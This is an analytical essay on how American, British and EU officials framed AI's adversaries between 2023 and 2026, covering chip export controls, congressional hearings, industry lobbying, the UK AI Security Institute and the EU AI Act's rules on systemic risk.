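Louder warnings about China did not bring stricter chip controls. In April 2025, the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market. It reversed the decision in July and then arranged for the government to take 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200. Officials relaxed both chip controls and model policy, so they were not simply replacing measures against one adversary with measures against the other.

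Supporters of selling AI chips to China could still treat it as a rival because they had changed what they meant by winning. Phenomenal World (2025) describes an earlier consensus that national security took priority over selling key technology to rivals, and attributes its breakdown partly to chip companies' desire for sales. At an event reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling the chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should be controlled but saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Senator Ted Cruz wanted the country to put beating China ahead of regulating AI, and none of the three disputed that China was the rival.

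### What the hearings can show

R Street describes a change in Congress, relying partly on two Senate hearings. In May 2023, a Judiciary subcommittee discussed licensing AI developers and perhaps creating an international regulator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the senators to regulate his industry. In May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", senators talked about beating China. Altman said there that requiring approval before companies released AI would be "disastrous".

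The contrast is real, but it rests on only two hearings. Different committees held them when different parties were in control, and the second was already titled as a hearing about a race. R Street's author also testifies to Congress in favour of light regulation, so he is not a neutral judge of its mood, though he does say that concern about misuse persisted in 2025.

The second hearing is better evidence that both parties had accepted the idea of a race with China. Cruz, the Republican chairman, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about regulation. But Cruz said that America had to beat China, and Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to Abiri.

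Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the themes of all six hearings that the Judiciary subcommittee held on overseeing AI in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She found that participants used stories about AI's effects to argue for some kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as infeasible or even anti-American. So appeals to patriotism were already being used against regulation when Democrats ran the Senate.

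Her study ends before Trump returned to office, so it can't measure a change in 2025. It also covers a single subcommittee, whose hearings on journalism and election fakes had little to do with terrorists or Chinese weapons. Neither she nor R Street counts how often speakers named each adversary. A good count would follow the same committees from 2023 to 2025 and record who was expected to do the harm in each misuse warning. It would have to separate warnings that China might attack from complaints that it might sell more software, since a search for "China" would return both.

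### Why China came to the front

Rivalry with China helps explain the chip rules, but it can't by itself explain what changed in 2025, because it began years earlier. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China set its goal for 2030. The bureau cited that goal in 2022.

Triolo's account has some support. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the chip rules to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had earlier studied threats to human existence at Oxford. Some of the people who first worried about dangerous AI in general may therefore have helped direct American policy at China. But that happened by October 2022, too early to explain a change between 2023 and 2025.

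The dates are evidence against the popular explanation that DeepSeek caused the later change. The company released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. Republicans had promised the revocation in their platform the previous July. The senators' "dominance" bill, the call for a Manhattan Project and the diffusion rule also came before R1.

DeepSeek strengthened arguments that people were already making. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung" American companies. Others used DeepSeek to defend export controls. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Opponents of export controls thought DeepSeek showed the limits of those controls.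 Because people used DeepSeek to support three different policies, it probably did not determine which one the government chose, but it did make it harder to argue that China was too far behind to matter.

The change of president explains more, including the timing of the revocation, the rejection of "safety" as a goal and the decision to drop the diffusion rule. It explains the choice of China less well. In January 2025, Axios reporters quoted by Transformer wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. Those officials wanted to restrict China's access to chips and, to a lesser extent, dangerous American models. Trump's officials still treated China as the rival but dropped most of the domestic restrictions.

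### What lobbying explains

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, gives the most detailed account of how technology companies have used the race with China to ask for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the co-authors summarised its argument in *Transformer*.

Some of their examples are from well before 2023, so DeepSeek and Trump's return to office cannot be why the companies began warning about China. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors.

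Their efforts grew as regulation came closer. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said this was mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. The campaign may have influenced him, but nothing in his explanation suggests that fear of China was decisive.

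In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war". Scale sold AI services to the Pentagon and had won a $249 million deal there in 2022. Many large technology companies had given money to the inauguration. Transformer lists gifts of $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, together about 2.5% of the $239 million raised. Gifts of this size are more likely to buy access than policy. Personal ties may have mattered more, since Sacks and other senior officials had worked or invested in the same circle of companies.

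The clearest documents are the comments that companies sent in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its action plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal, giving competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let companies train models on copyrighted work. These proposals may have merit, but China is a weak reason for some of them. China's behaviour doesn't affect whether a copyright rule treats writers fairly, only how much the United States would give up by adopting a fair one.

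Political scientists call it "securitisation" when speakers get an issue accepted as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that anyone could get a measure through by attaching the word China to it.

Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation argued, as R Street did, that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to compete with China. In July 2025, the Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the Republican budget bill.

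Companies also wanted different things from the rivalry with China. In March 2025 Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and for government tests of whether models could help with biological weapons and hacking. Google worried that export controls would burden American cloud companies. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. If all of them name China and the government grants some of their requests, lobbying may explain which remedies the government chose, but not why it chose China as the adversary.

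Government can also influence what companies say. R Street suggests that Altman and other executives changed their approach between 2023 and 2025 partly because the government had changed its own. Companies had good reason to talk about safety to Biden's officials and about dominance to Trump's. OpenAI's comments show what its lobbyists thought would work in March 2025. To show that lobbying changed policy, researchers would need evidence that officials changed their minds after hearing from a company, or cases where similar officials made different choices with and without lobbying.

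Some of the lobbying came from outside industry. Transformer says that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and RAND, two of the think tanks that seem to have shaped Biden's chip policy. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its main funder. Critics often accuse the foundation of exaggerating the danger from terrorists and runaway AI, but here organisations it supported helped to strengthen a policy aimed at a rival state.

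On balance, long-standing rivalry made China the default adversary, and the change of president best explains why safety rules were weakened in 2025. DeepSeek gave the new officials a timely argument for weakening them. Lobbying probably had its largest effect on the policies the government justified by citing China, especially on regulation and chip sales, where companies had the most money at stake.

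### Export controls turned on an American company

In 2026 the balance shifted again because of one American model's capabilities. After Anthropic announced Mythos, David Feith of the Hudson Institute told a congressional committee that the model had shown both the risks and the opportunities of advanced AI in fields such as hacking. He immediately went on to say that smuggled chips might be undermining years of bipartisan policy towards China. A House committee held a hearing that year called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". According to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, the committee's chairman cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case and said that America had to keep a decisive lead.

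On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which restored a milder form of the oversight he had revoked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers could voluntarily let the government examine a model for 30 days before they released it to trusted partners. Trump also addressed both kinds of adversary in the order, telling prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted cybercrime and agencies to protect American technology from foreign adversaries.

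Trump's order was narrower than Biden's in that officials would test only a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it was covered. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping a novice make a pathogen might have met Biden's definition but not Trump's. The research service saw this as part of a move from "safety" to "security", and warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join.

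Ten days later Commerce abandoned the voluntary approach for one company, Anthropic, and issued an export-control order that led it to withdraw Mythos and Fable. The research service suggests that Congress look at how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply voluntarily. A company that lets officials examine a powerful model before release gives them the evidence they would need to restrict it.

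That same month, officials were as worried about China as ever. Bessent had said in May that talks with Beijing would aim to keep models from non-state actors, but he now said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", according to Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). ArcaMax quotes a more sceptical commentator, Khawam, who accepts that the competition is real but says people use it to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

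The action against Anthropic shows how years of concentrating on China had shaped the legal tools available to US officials. The government had spent those years building and refining export controls, while its only compulsory scheme for dangerous models had lasted less than 15 months. When officials wanted to act quickly against a model, they used a law that treats people differently by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, a British hospital's security team would have lost access to Fable, while an American criminal could have kept using it.

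## The United Kingdom, 2023 to 2025

On October 26, 2023, nine days after the United States tightened its chip export rules, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Britain would offer to test American companies' AI models and would invite other governments to a meeting. Britain manufactures no advanced AI chips, so it could not try to slow China the way the United States did.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He said terrorist groups could use AI to spread fear and destruction, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse. He did not name any hostile state. He also mentioned that people might lose control of AI altogether, but told his listeners not to worry about it.

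Sunak proposed mild remedies. A new AI Safety Institute would test models, using access that companies had agreed to give, and the government would not "rush to regulate". The following week he would host the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He had invited China, though some people wanted to exclude it, because he saw "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

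### An adversary every guest shared

Sunak wanted the summit to produce the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks, and he wanted a global panel of experts modelled on the one that reports on climate change. China was unlikely to sign a statement that presented it as the danger, but its government fears terrorists and fraudsters as much as any other does. Because Sunak needed every attending country to sign, he had good reason to name an adversary they all shared, and China did sign the Bletchley Declaration.

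This is an inference, because Sunak explained why he had invited China but not why he had named terrorists and criminals. He may have thought they were the most likely people to misuse AI, or the easiest for the public to picture.

British officials were worried about hostile states at the time. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), the NCSC used its 2023 review to identify "state-aligned" groups as a new threat to power, water and other critical services, in addition to the existing one from states. Some of these groups wanted to move from defacing websites to causing real destruction. The review treated AI as a separate threat, which "bad actors" would use to improve their existing methods. This separation may have suited a government that wanted to work with China on AI safety, but different officials may simply have written about each subject.

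### What the government's analysts expected

On the day of the speech, Sunak published work by his government's analysts, including *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The analysts used a standard scale in which each phrase describing likelihood stands for a range of probabilities.

| Judgement about the period to 2025 | Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
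| AI will help less skilled attackers do things they couldn't do before | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Physical supply chains will still hinder the use of AI for sophisticated terrorist attacks | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Criminals will take up AI as fast as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Activists and lone actors will use it for their own purposes | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
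| Open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

Under the heading "Threat actors", the analysts wrote one paragraph each on less skilled attackers, criminals and terrorists, and none on states. They had excluded military uses of AI, which explains part of the gap, but they did cover hacking and disinformation, which governments often engage in.

The analysts thought AI had the "potential" to improve terrorists' propaganda, recruitment, fundraising, weapons development and attack planning, but they put no probability on it. Someone with good instructions for a chemical weapon would still have to get the components and equipment, and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. But these barriers had been falling, and AI could speed that up.

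The analysts expected the most likely and most damaging risks before 2025 to be digital ones, such as fraud, hacking, impersonation and images of child abuse. Sunak began his speech with weapons and terrorists. Anyone who heard only the speech would have had a poor idea of what the analysts expected to happen first, though a prime minister can reasonably put the worst danger ahead of the most likely one.

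### Who gains most and who is most dangerous

Three months later, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* brought states back into the discussion. It sorted attackers by skill and resources instead of by whether they worked for a government. Highly capable states were alone in the top group. The middle group included less capable states, organised criminals and the companies that sell hacking tools to governments. Hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and politically motivated hackers were in the least skilled group.

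Officials then estimated how much AI would help each group over two years. The least skilled would gain the most in phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files, though "from low base". The middle group would gain very little in writing malicious software. Highly capable states might gain more, because there was a "realistic possibility", meaning a 40–50% chance, that they had collected enough malicious software to train a model on it.

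Ministers could therefore name either amateurs or states as the adversary, depending on whether they asked whose abilities AI would improve most or who would be most dangerous afterwards. The NCSC's press release led with ransomware, a fair choice for an agency that mainly advises businesses and public services, but its headline left out the assessment of states.

The pattern continued under a new government. The head of the NCSC gave a first major speech in December 2024. In its summary of the speech, the NCSC accused China-linked hackers of targeting democratic institutions and called Iran-based hackers aggressive. It discussed AI when describing the criminal threat.

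By May 2025 the NCSC expected AI hacking tools to spread to more "state and non-state actors". It thought AI would help find zero-days, mainly for skilled groups that could adapt models or build their own. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Mythos was finding thousands of zero-days. Anyone with access to a commercial model like Mythos could have an ability that the NCSC had associated with a well-equipped state.

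### A new name for the institute

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* lists the dangers starting with state-sponsored hackers, who were using AI to write malicious code and find weaknesses in systems, then criminals who used deepfakes for fraud, and then people who used AI to help them plan violence.

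Kyle also called on "the democratic world" to rally together and maintain its leadership in AI. This was a change of tone from Sunak, who had wanted to engage all the leading AI powers. But Kyle did not name China as an adversary or propose anything to hold it back. His main remedy, like Sunak's, was for the institute to test models with the companies' cooperation, and he promised that the testing would not be a "barrier to market access".

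In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both had a reason to play down the change, but their statements are the best evidence of how far the research changed. The subjects Kyle listed in Munich support what they said. The institute's scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control, all of which Sunak had warned about in 2023.

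But Hogarth's account leaves out part of the original plan. Sunak had said that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Kyle now ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

He also said a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, beginning with AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and would share the results with allies instead of publishing them.

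In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use this figure to judge both how quickly Chinese developers are catching up and how soon a criminal gang can download a similar ability. The institute still studies how AI persuades people, so its new name did not confine it to weapons and crime.

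Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw a broader government turn towards using AI in defence. In a statement on the renaming, Khlaaf (2025) cited the AI Security Institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign of this turn. She feared that systems would be approved after superficial tests even though attackers could hack them or extract secrets from them.

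Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess what advanced models could do in science that might also have military uses. Khlaaf also demanded that evaluation be independent of partnerships with industry, and this demand is harder to dismiss. In the press release about the new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. A government that wants a company's help with growth may find it awkward to publish bad news about that company's models.

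### A strategy about states

The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025*, published that June, described growing competition between great powers and possible direct confrontation with adversaries. According to Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, Russia was the single greatest source of threats, and China and Iran were also strategic challenges.

This ranking makes British policy on AI hard to compare with American policy. The main rival state of the United States is also its main competitor in AI, so American officials can present chip controls and faster development as an answer to both problems. Russia, the most dangerous adversary in the British ranking, builds none of the leading models. Staying ahead of Russia in AI research would do little to stop Russian hackers, who can use models that other countries have released.

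Ministers also avoided treating China purely as an enemy. In *Contradiction at the heart of National Security Strategy*, a City AM columnist found only 20 uses of the word "China" in the strategy's nearly 16,000 words, and thought this far too few given the scale of Chinese spying. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, told MPs that not engaging with China was "no choice at all", according to Newswav's *UK seeks ‘trade and investment relationship’ with China despite spying risk*. Sunak had defended inviting China to Bletchley in much the same way.

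The strategy's plans for AI were mostly about Britain's own abilities. techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025), from the technology industry's trade body, lists the aims as more national capacity, faster adoption and a better understanding of the security risks. The government would increase its computing power at least twentyfold by 2030 and keep the AI Security Institute. When an MP asked about progress that October, a technology minister cited the same computing target, a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, and the institute's research (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

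The government wanted growth, and it wanted other countries, including allies, to have less power to coerce Britain. It was not really racing, because it accepted that complete independence in AI would not always be possible. The joint committee's witnesses largely agreed that Britain should depend less on both the United States and China. The committee published its report in March 2026, and three months later British users lost access to Mythos and Fable because of the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic.

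Terrorists remained in the strategy but received less attention. Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote in his foreword that the traditional terrorist threat "endures" and promised to do more about "violence-fixated individuals" (Rowe, 2025, *National Security Strategy 2025*). The government also planned to spend £1 billion on a network of biosecurity centres (BBC, *UK must prepare for war scenario, government warns*), which could help against a natural outbreak as well as an attack.

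Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, still thought the strategy had neglected the internet. In MCAC's *UK terror watchdog warns national security plan ignores escalating online threats*, he calls this "a very surprising omission", because both terrorists and hostile states now rely heavily on digital channels. His complaint suggests that the strategy paid attention to states but not to what they do online.

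### Criminals first again

In April 2026, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, listed adversaries in the reverse of Kyle's order. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, he blamed attacks first on criminal syndicates, then on ransomware gangs that target children's nurseries, and last on hostile states, which he did not name. He said these states had decided to "quietly hollow us out" by hacking businesses and logistics systems instead of confronting Britain directly. The National Cyber Security Centre had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, over twice as many as the year before.

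Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Jarvis warned that AI was "lowering the barrier to entry for our adversaries". He offered £90 million for cyber resilience, asked large organisations to sign a public pledge on security, and invited AI companies to build national defences with the government. These measures would help against either a gang or a foreign intelligence service.

The order in which ministers name adversaries is weak evidence of a trend, because their audiences differ. Kyle was speaking to a conference of defence and foreign ministers, who deal mainly with states. Jarvis was asking businesses to protect themselves, and most businesses expect their attackers to be criminals.

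### Why the emphasis moved

The change of government explains only part of the shift in UK policy. Labour kept the institute and its reliance on voluntary testing. John Bew, who led work on the 2025 strategy, had also written those of 2021 and 2023 and had advised four administrations on foreign policy (Hoover Institution, 2025). Labour's priorities probably do explain the team on criminal misuse, since Kyle's department presented protection from crime as a founding principle of its approach to AI.

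American pressure may explain why Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists were not judging bias or free speech. Days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had spoken in Paris against AI regulation, and President Trump's January order had called for AI free from "ideological bias". Kyle also praised American companies for taking security seriously. No public document shows that Washington asked for any of this. Kyle may have done it without being asked, because the institute depended on American companies for early access to their models. Britain also renamed its institute four months before the United States renamed its own, so it was not copying the American name.

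The institute's ties to the intelligence agencies were too old to have caused a sudden change. Sunak's analysts had already drawn on intelligence in 2023, and those ties help explain why British testing focused on weapons and hacking from the start. Closer cooperation in 2025 may have made it easier for ministers to talk about rival states, but the agencies had been warning about those states throughout.

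DeepSeek had the clearest influence on Kyle's speech, which he gave less than four weeks after the company released R1. He cited it as proof of how suddenly AI could advance. His order to test models from every country, including open ones, was an obvious response to a capable Chinese model that anyone could download. It also let Britain respond to a Chinese company without calling China an enemy.

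British ministers still have reasons to be careful. In *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), Taylor describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China while calls for regulation grow louder. Ministers could lose the relationship with China by treating it as the main adversary in AI, or damage the one with the United States by imposing strict rules on American companies. They can warn about criminals without putting either relationship at risk.

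## The European Union, 2023 to 2025

While British ministers relied on AI companies' voluntary cooperation, the European Union (EU) was finishing a binding law. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mostly treats AI as a product that might harm people's health, safety or rights, much as older EU laws treat toys and medical devices. It does not present either terrorists or a rival state as the main danger.

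Elsewhere, EU trade officials worried about China, diplomats accused Russia, and the police agency Europol warned about criminals and terrorists. Neither rival states nor terrorists dominated EU policy as a whole, mainly because different officials dealt with each under different laws.

### A law about products

The Act opens with recitals, paragraphs that explain its purpose. The first lists its aims as a working single market, innovation, and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones. Companies that make high-risk systems must check them against these requirements, keep technical records and attach the CE mark, also used on toys and kettles. They can then sell their systems anywhere in the EU.

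The AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 states that national security is the "sole responsibility" of member states. Governments wanted this exclusion to be broad. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) notes that the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that a similar exception covered only purely governmental activity, whereas the Act also exempts private companies doing national security work.

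The AI Act's recitals mention terrorists as people the police are looking for. Recital 33 would let police use live face recognition in public places for only a few purposes, including preventing a terrorist attack. Recital 28, on the misuse of AI, covers manipulation, exploitation and social control, and the most likely culprits are companies and governments, including European ones.

*Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, compares the Act with nine kinds of malicious use. It finds that the Act does not directly cover four of them: biological and chemical weapons, AI systems deliberately set loose to do harm, autonomous weapons, and concentration of power. The Act partly covers disinformation, abusive images, fraud and hacking. It deals extensively only with state surveillance and oppression, a focus the institute attributes partly to the example of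 authoritarian governments, notably China's. So China influenced the Act mainly as an example of what Europe's own governments should not do.

The gaps in the AI Act are partly deliberate. Making a biological weapon and hacking a hospital were already crimes, and legislators did not want to ban them twice. The Act also leaves out personal use of AI, because enforcing rules on it would require mass surveillance. A lone attacker who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon may be committing a crime, but only the company that made the chatbot has duties under the Act.

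### The words missing from recital 110

Those duties come from the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. *Recital 110* of the Act lists these risks without naming an attacker. They include lowering "barriers to entry" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and helping people find and exploit software flaws.

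Much of the recital's wording closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments published in October 2023 with the EU's participation. The G7 code warned that AI could lower barriers to entry "including for non-state actors", but the EU's legislators left those words out. They may have wanted to cover every attacker, or just to shorten the text. The omission makes little practical difference. Barriers to entry mostly stop people who lack skill or money, so this part of the recital is still mainly a warning about non-state actors.

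Under the Act, the Commission can also fine a developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. Biden's order only required companies to report to the government. So although the EU talked about terrorists less than the United States did, it adopted a stronger remedy against their misuse of AI.

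### Who the Code of Practice guards against

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice to help developers comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, as CSET notes, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most capable models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

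Before releasing a model, a company that signs must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and starts again, or holds the model back. In most cases outside evaluators must also test the model.

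The chapter describes the danger from weapons as significantly lowering barriers for "malicious actors" or significantly increasing the harm they could do. The second part of this description could apply to governments too. The chapter lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk. Testers who try to get dangerous help out of a model must be at least as skilled at it as the attackers in the scenario they are studying. Companies therefore have to describe an adversary even though the EU has not chosen one. This partly answers Zhang's complaint that developers leave their assumptions about attackers unstated.

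The chapter is more specific about theft. Companies must set a "Security Goal" that covers "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". A foreign intelligence service could count as an "other expected" actor, but the company decides whether to expect one. The chapter refers companies to a report by the think tank RAND, which defines five levels of security by the attackers each can stop. The Code's two named kinds of attacker roughly match those at the third level, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not the most capable states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended much the same standard.

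A company doesn't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, which is sensible because a thief would gain little. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so the exemption could soon cover many models that developers now guard. The security rules also stop applying once a company publishes a model's parameters, though the company must still judge whether publication is safe.

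The EU's ability to check any of this depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of watching the frontier of AI development. They thought Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, had been much better at recruiting.

### Where a state was the adversary

In March 2023 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe should "de-risk" its relationship with China without cutting economic ties. That June the Commission published an Economic Security Strategy, which covered the dangers of fragile supply chains, attacks on infrastructure, technology leakage, and governments that use trade as a weapon. Officials presented the strategy as aimed at no particular country.

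In October 2023 the Commission listed ten critical areas of technology and asked member states to assess four of them first: advanced chips, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The criteria included the risk of human rights abuses and the risk that a country would combine civilian and military research, a practice usually called "military-civil fusion" in China's case. The Commission evidently had China in mind, but it asked only for a study of the risks. In January 2025 it recommended, but did not require, that member states review their companies' foreign investments in chips, AI and quantum technology.

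The Netherlands took stronger action, because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's best machines out of China. Under pressure from Washington, which had restricted its own exports in 2022, it also required export licences from September 2023 for some older but still advanced machines. The Dutch rules named no country either. The government said it wanted to prevent undesirable military uses, avoid strategic dependence and keep the Netherlands' technological lead. But that year the Dutch intelligence service called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security.

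Export controls in the EU are mostly national. EU law sets a common list of goods that could have military uses, but each government issues its own licences and can add goods to its own list. In September 2025 the Commission added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to the common list, which reduced the differences between countries.

EU officials were much more willing to name Russia. EU diplomats have had a team exposing Russian disinformation since 2015. Their first annual report on foreign information manipulation, in February 2023, examined 100 incidents and found Russia involved in 88 and China in 17. In July 2023 the EU sanctioned people and organisations behind a Russian campaign that copied the websites of newspapers and governments. Generative AI makes such campaigns cheaper and their output harder to recognise.

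The EU responded by imposing sanctions, exposing the campaigns, and placing duties on large online platforms. As in Britain, faster AI research would not have helped against Russia, and many of the platform duties also work against domestic fraudsters. These warnings about a rival state therefore led to little that resembled the American race with China.

### Europol's criminals and terrorists

Europol helps national police forces but can't arrest anyone or regulate AI companies. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it warned that criminals could use chatbots like it for fraud, disinformation and hacking. It noted that most of the information these chatbots gave was already public, but that they let someone with no prior knowledge learn about crimes from burglary to terrorism much faster.

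Europol's later warnings followed cases that police were seeing, in which extremists used AI to make propaganda and offenders used it to make images of child sexual abuse. In February 2025, Europol supported an operation in 19 countries that led to 25 arrests over such images. The harms in these warnings were less dramatic than a plague, but the evidence for them was stronger.

In its March 2025 assessment of organised crime, Europol also warned that criminal networks were working as proxies for hostile governments and that AI was speeding up their crimes. These proxies undermine the EU's division of labour. If a gang attacks a hospital for a foreign government, police investigate the gang, diplomats deal with the government, and the AI Act covers only the companies whose tools the gang used.

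### What a network of words can show

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI that the EU, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. They linked terms that appeared together in any 15-word stretch of text. For each term, they measured how many others it was linked to (degree centrality) and how well connected those terms were (eigenvector centrality).

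To find the terms closest to "safety", they used normalised pointwise mutual information. If *p(x)* and *p(y)* are the shares of windows that contain each term, and *p(x,y)* is the share that contain both, it equals

log[*p(x,y)* / (*p(x)p(y)*)] / −log *p(x,y)*.

A value of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always do.

| Texts | Highest degree centrality | Highest eigenvector centrality | Closest to "safety" |
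|---|---|---|---|
| EU | high_risk (0.367) | conformity_assessment (0.455) | health (0.517) |
| United States | risk (0.388) | education (0.437) | robustness (0.383) |
| China | *anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) | generated content (0.484) | stability (0.242) |

Conformity assessment means checking that a product meets the rules. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States governs it as a system to optimise, and China governs it as infrastructure on which social order depends.

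The EU result rests on a reasonable amount of data. A word that appears once falls in 15 overlapping windows. "Health" fell in 975 windows, equivalent to 65 appearances, and 715 of those windows also contained "safety". The result may still partly reflect a stock phrase, since "health, safety and fundamental rights" recurs throughout the AI Act. The American result is much weaker because "robustness" fell in only 15 windows, so it apparently appeared once.

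The study only indirectly supports the idea that neither adversary dominated EU policy, because Guo and Zhang did not code which adversary each text named. They collected documents on AI governance, such as Biden's executive order, and neither China nor chips is among the leading terms in the American results, even though the strongest American measures of the period were chip rules aimed at China. The same choice of texts could easily miss the EU's economic security policy.

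### Why the EU divided its warnings

The EU's limited powers best explain the AI Act. Its treaties let it pass laws for the single market but leave national security to member states, so the Commission had good reason to present AI as a product. Timing also mattered, because the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when few politicians were worried about chatbots helping terrorists, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models to an existing design.

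The EU's limited powers don't fully explain why its Economic Security Strategy didn't name China. The EU can regulate trade and impose sanctions, and it used both powers against Russia. It could have named China without controlling member states' armed forces.

Member states' disagreements over China explain that omission better. Since 2019 the EU has officially described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival all at once. German carmakers depend heavily on Chinese customers, and Hungary has welcomed Chinese factories. Lithuania takes a harder line, having lost much of its trade with China after letting Taiwan open an office in Vilnius. When governments voted in October 2024 on tariffs for Chinese electric cars, ten voted in favour, five against and twelve abstained. Wording that applied to every country let all the member states support a policy whose main target was obvious.

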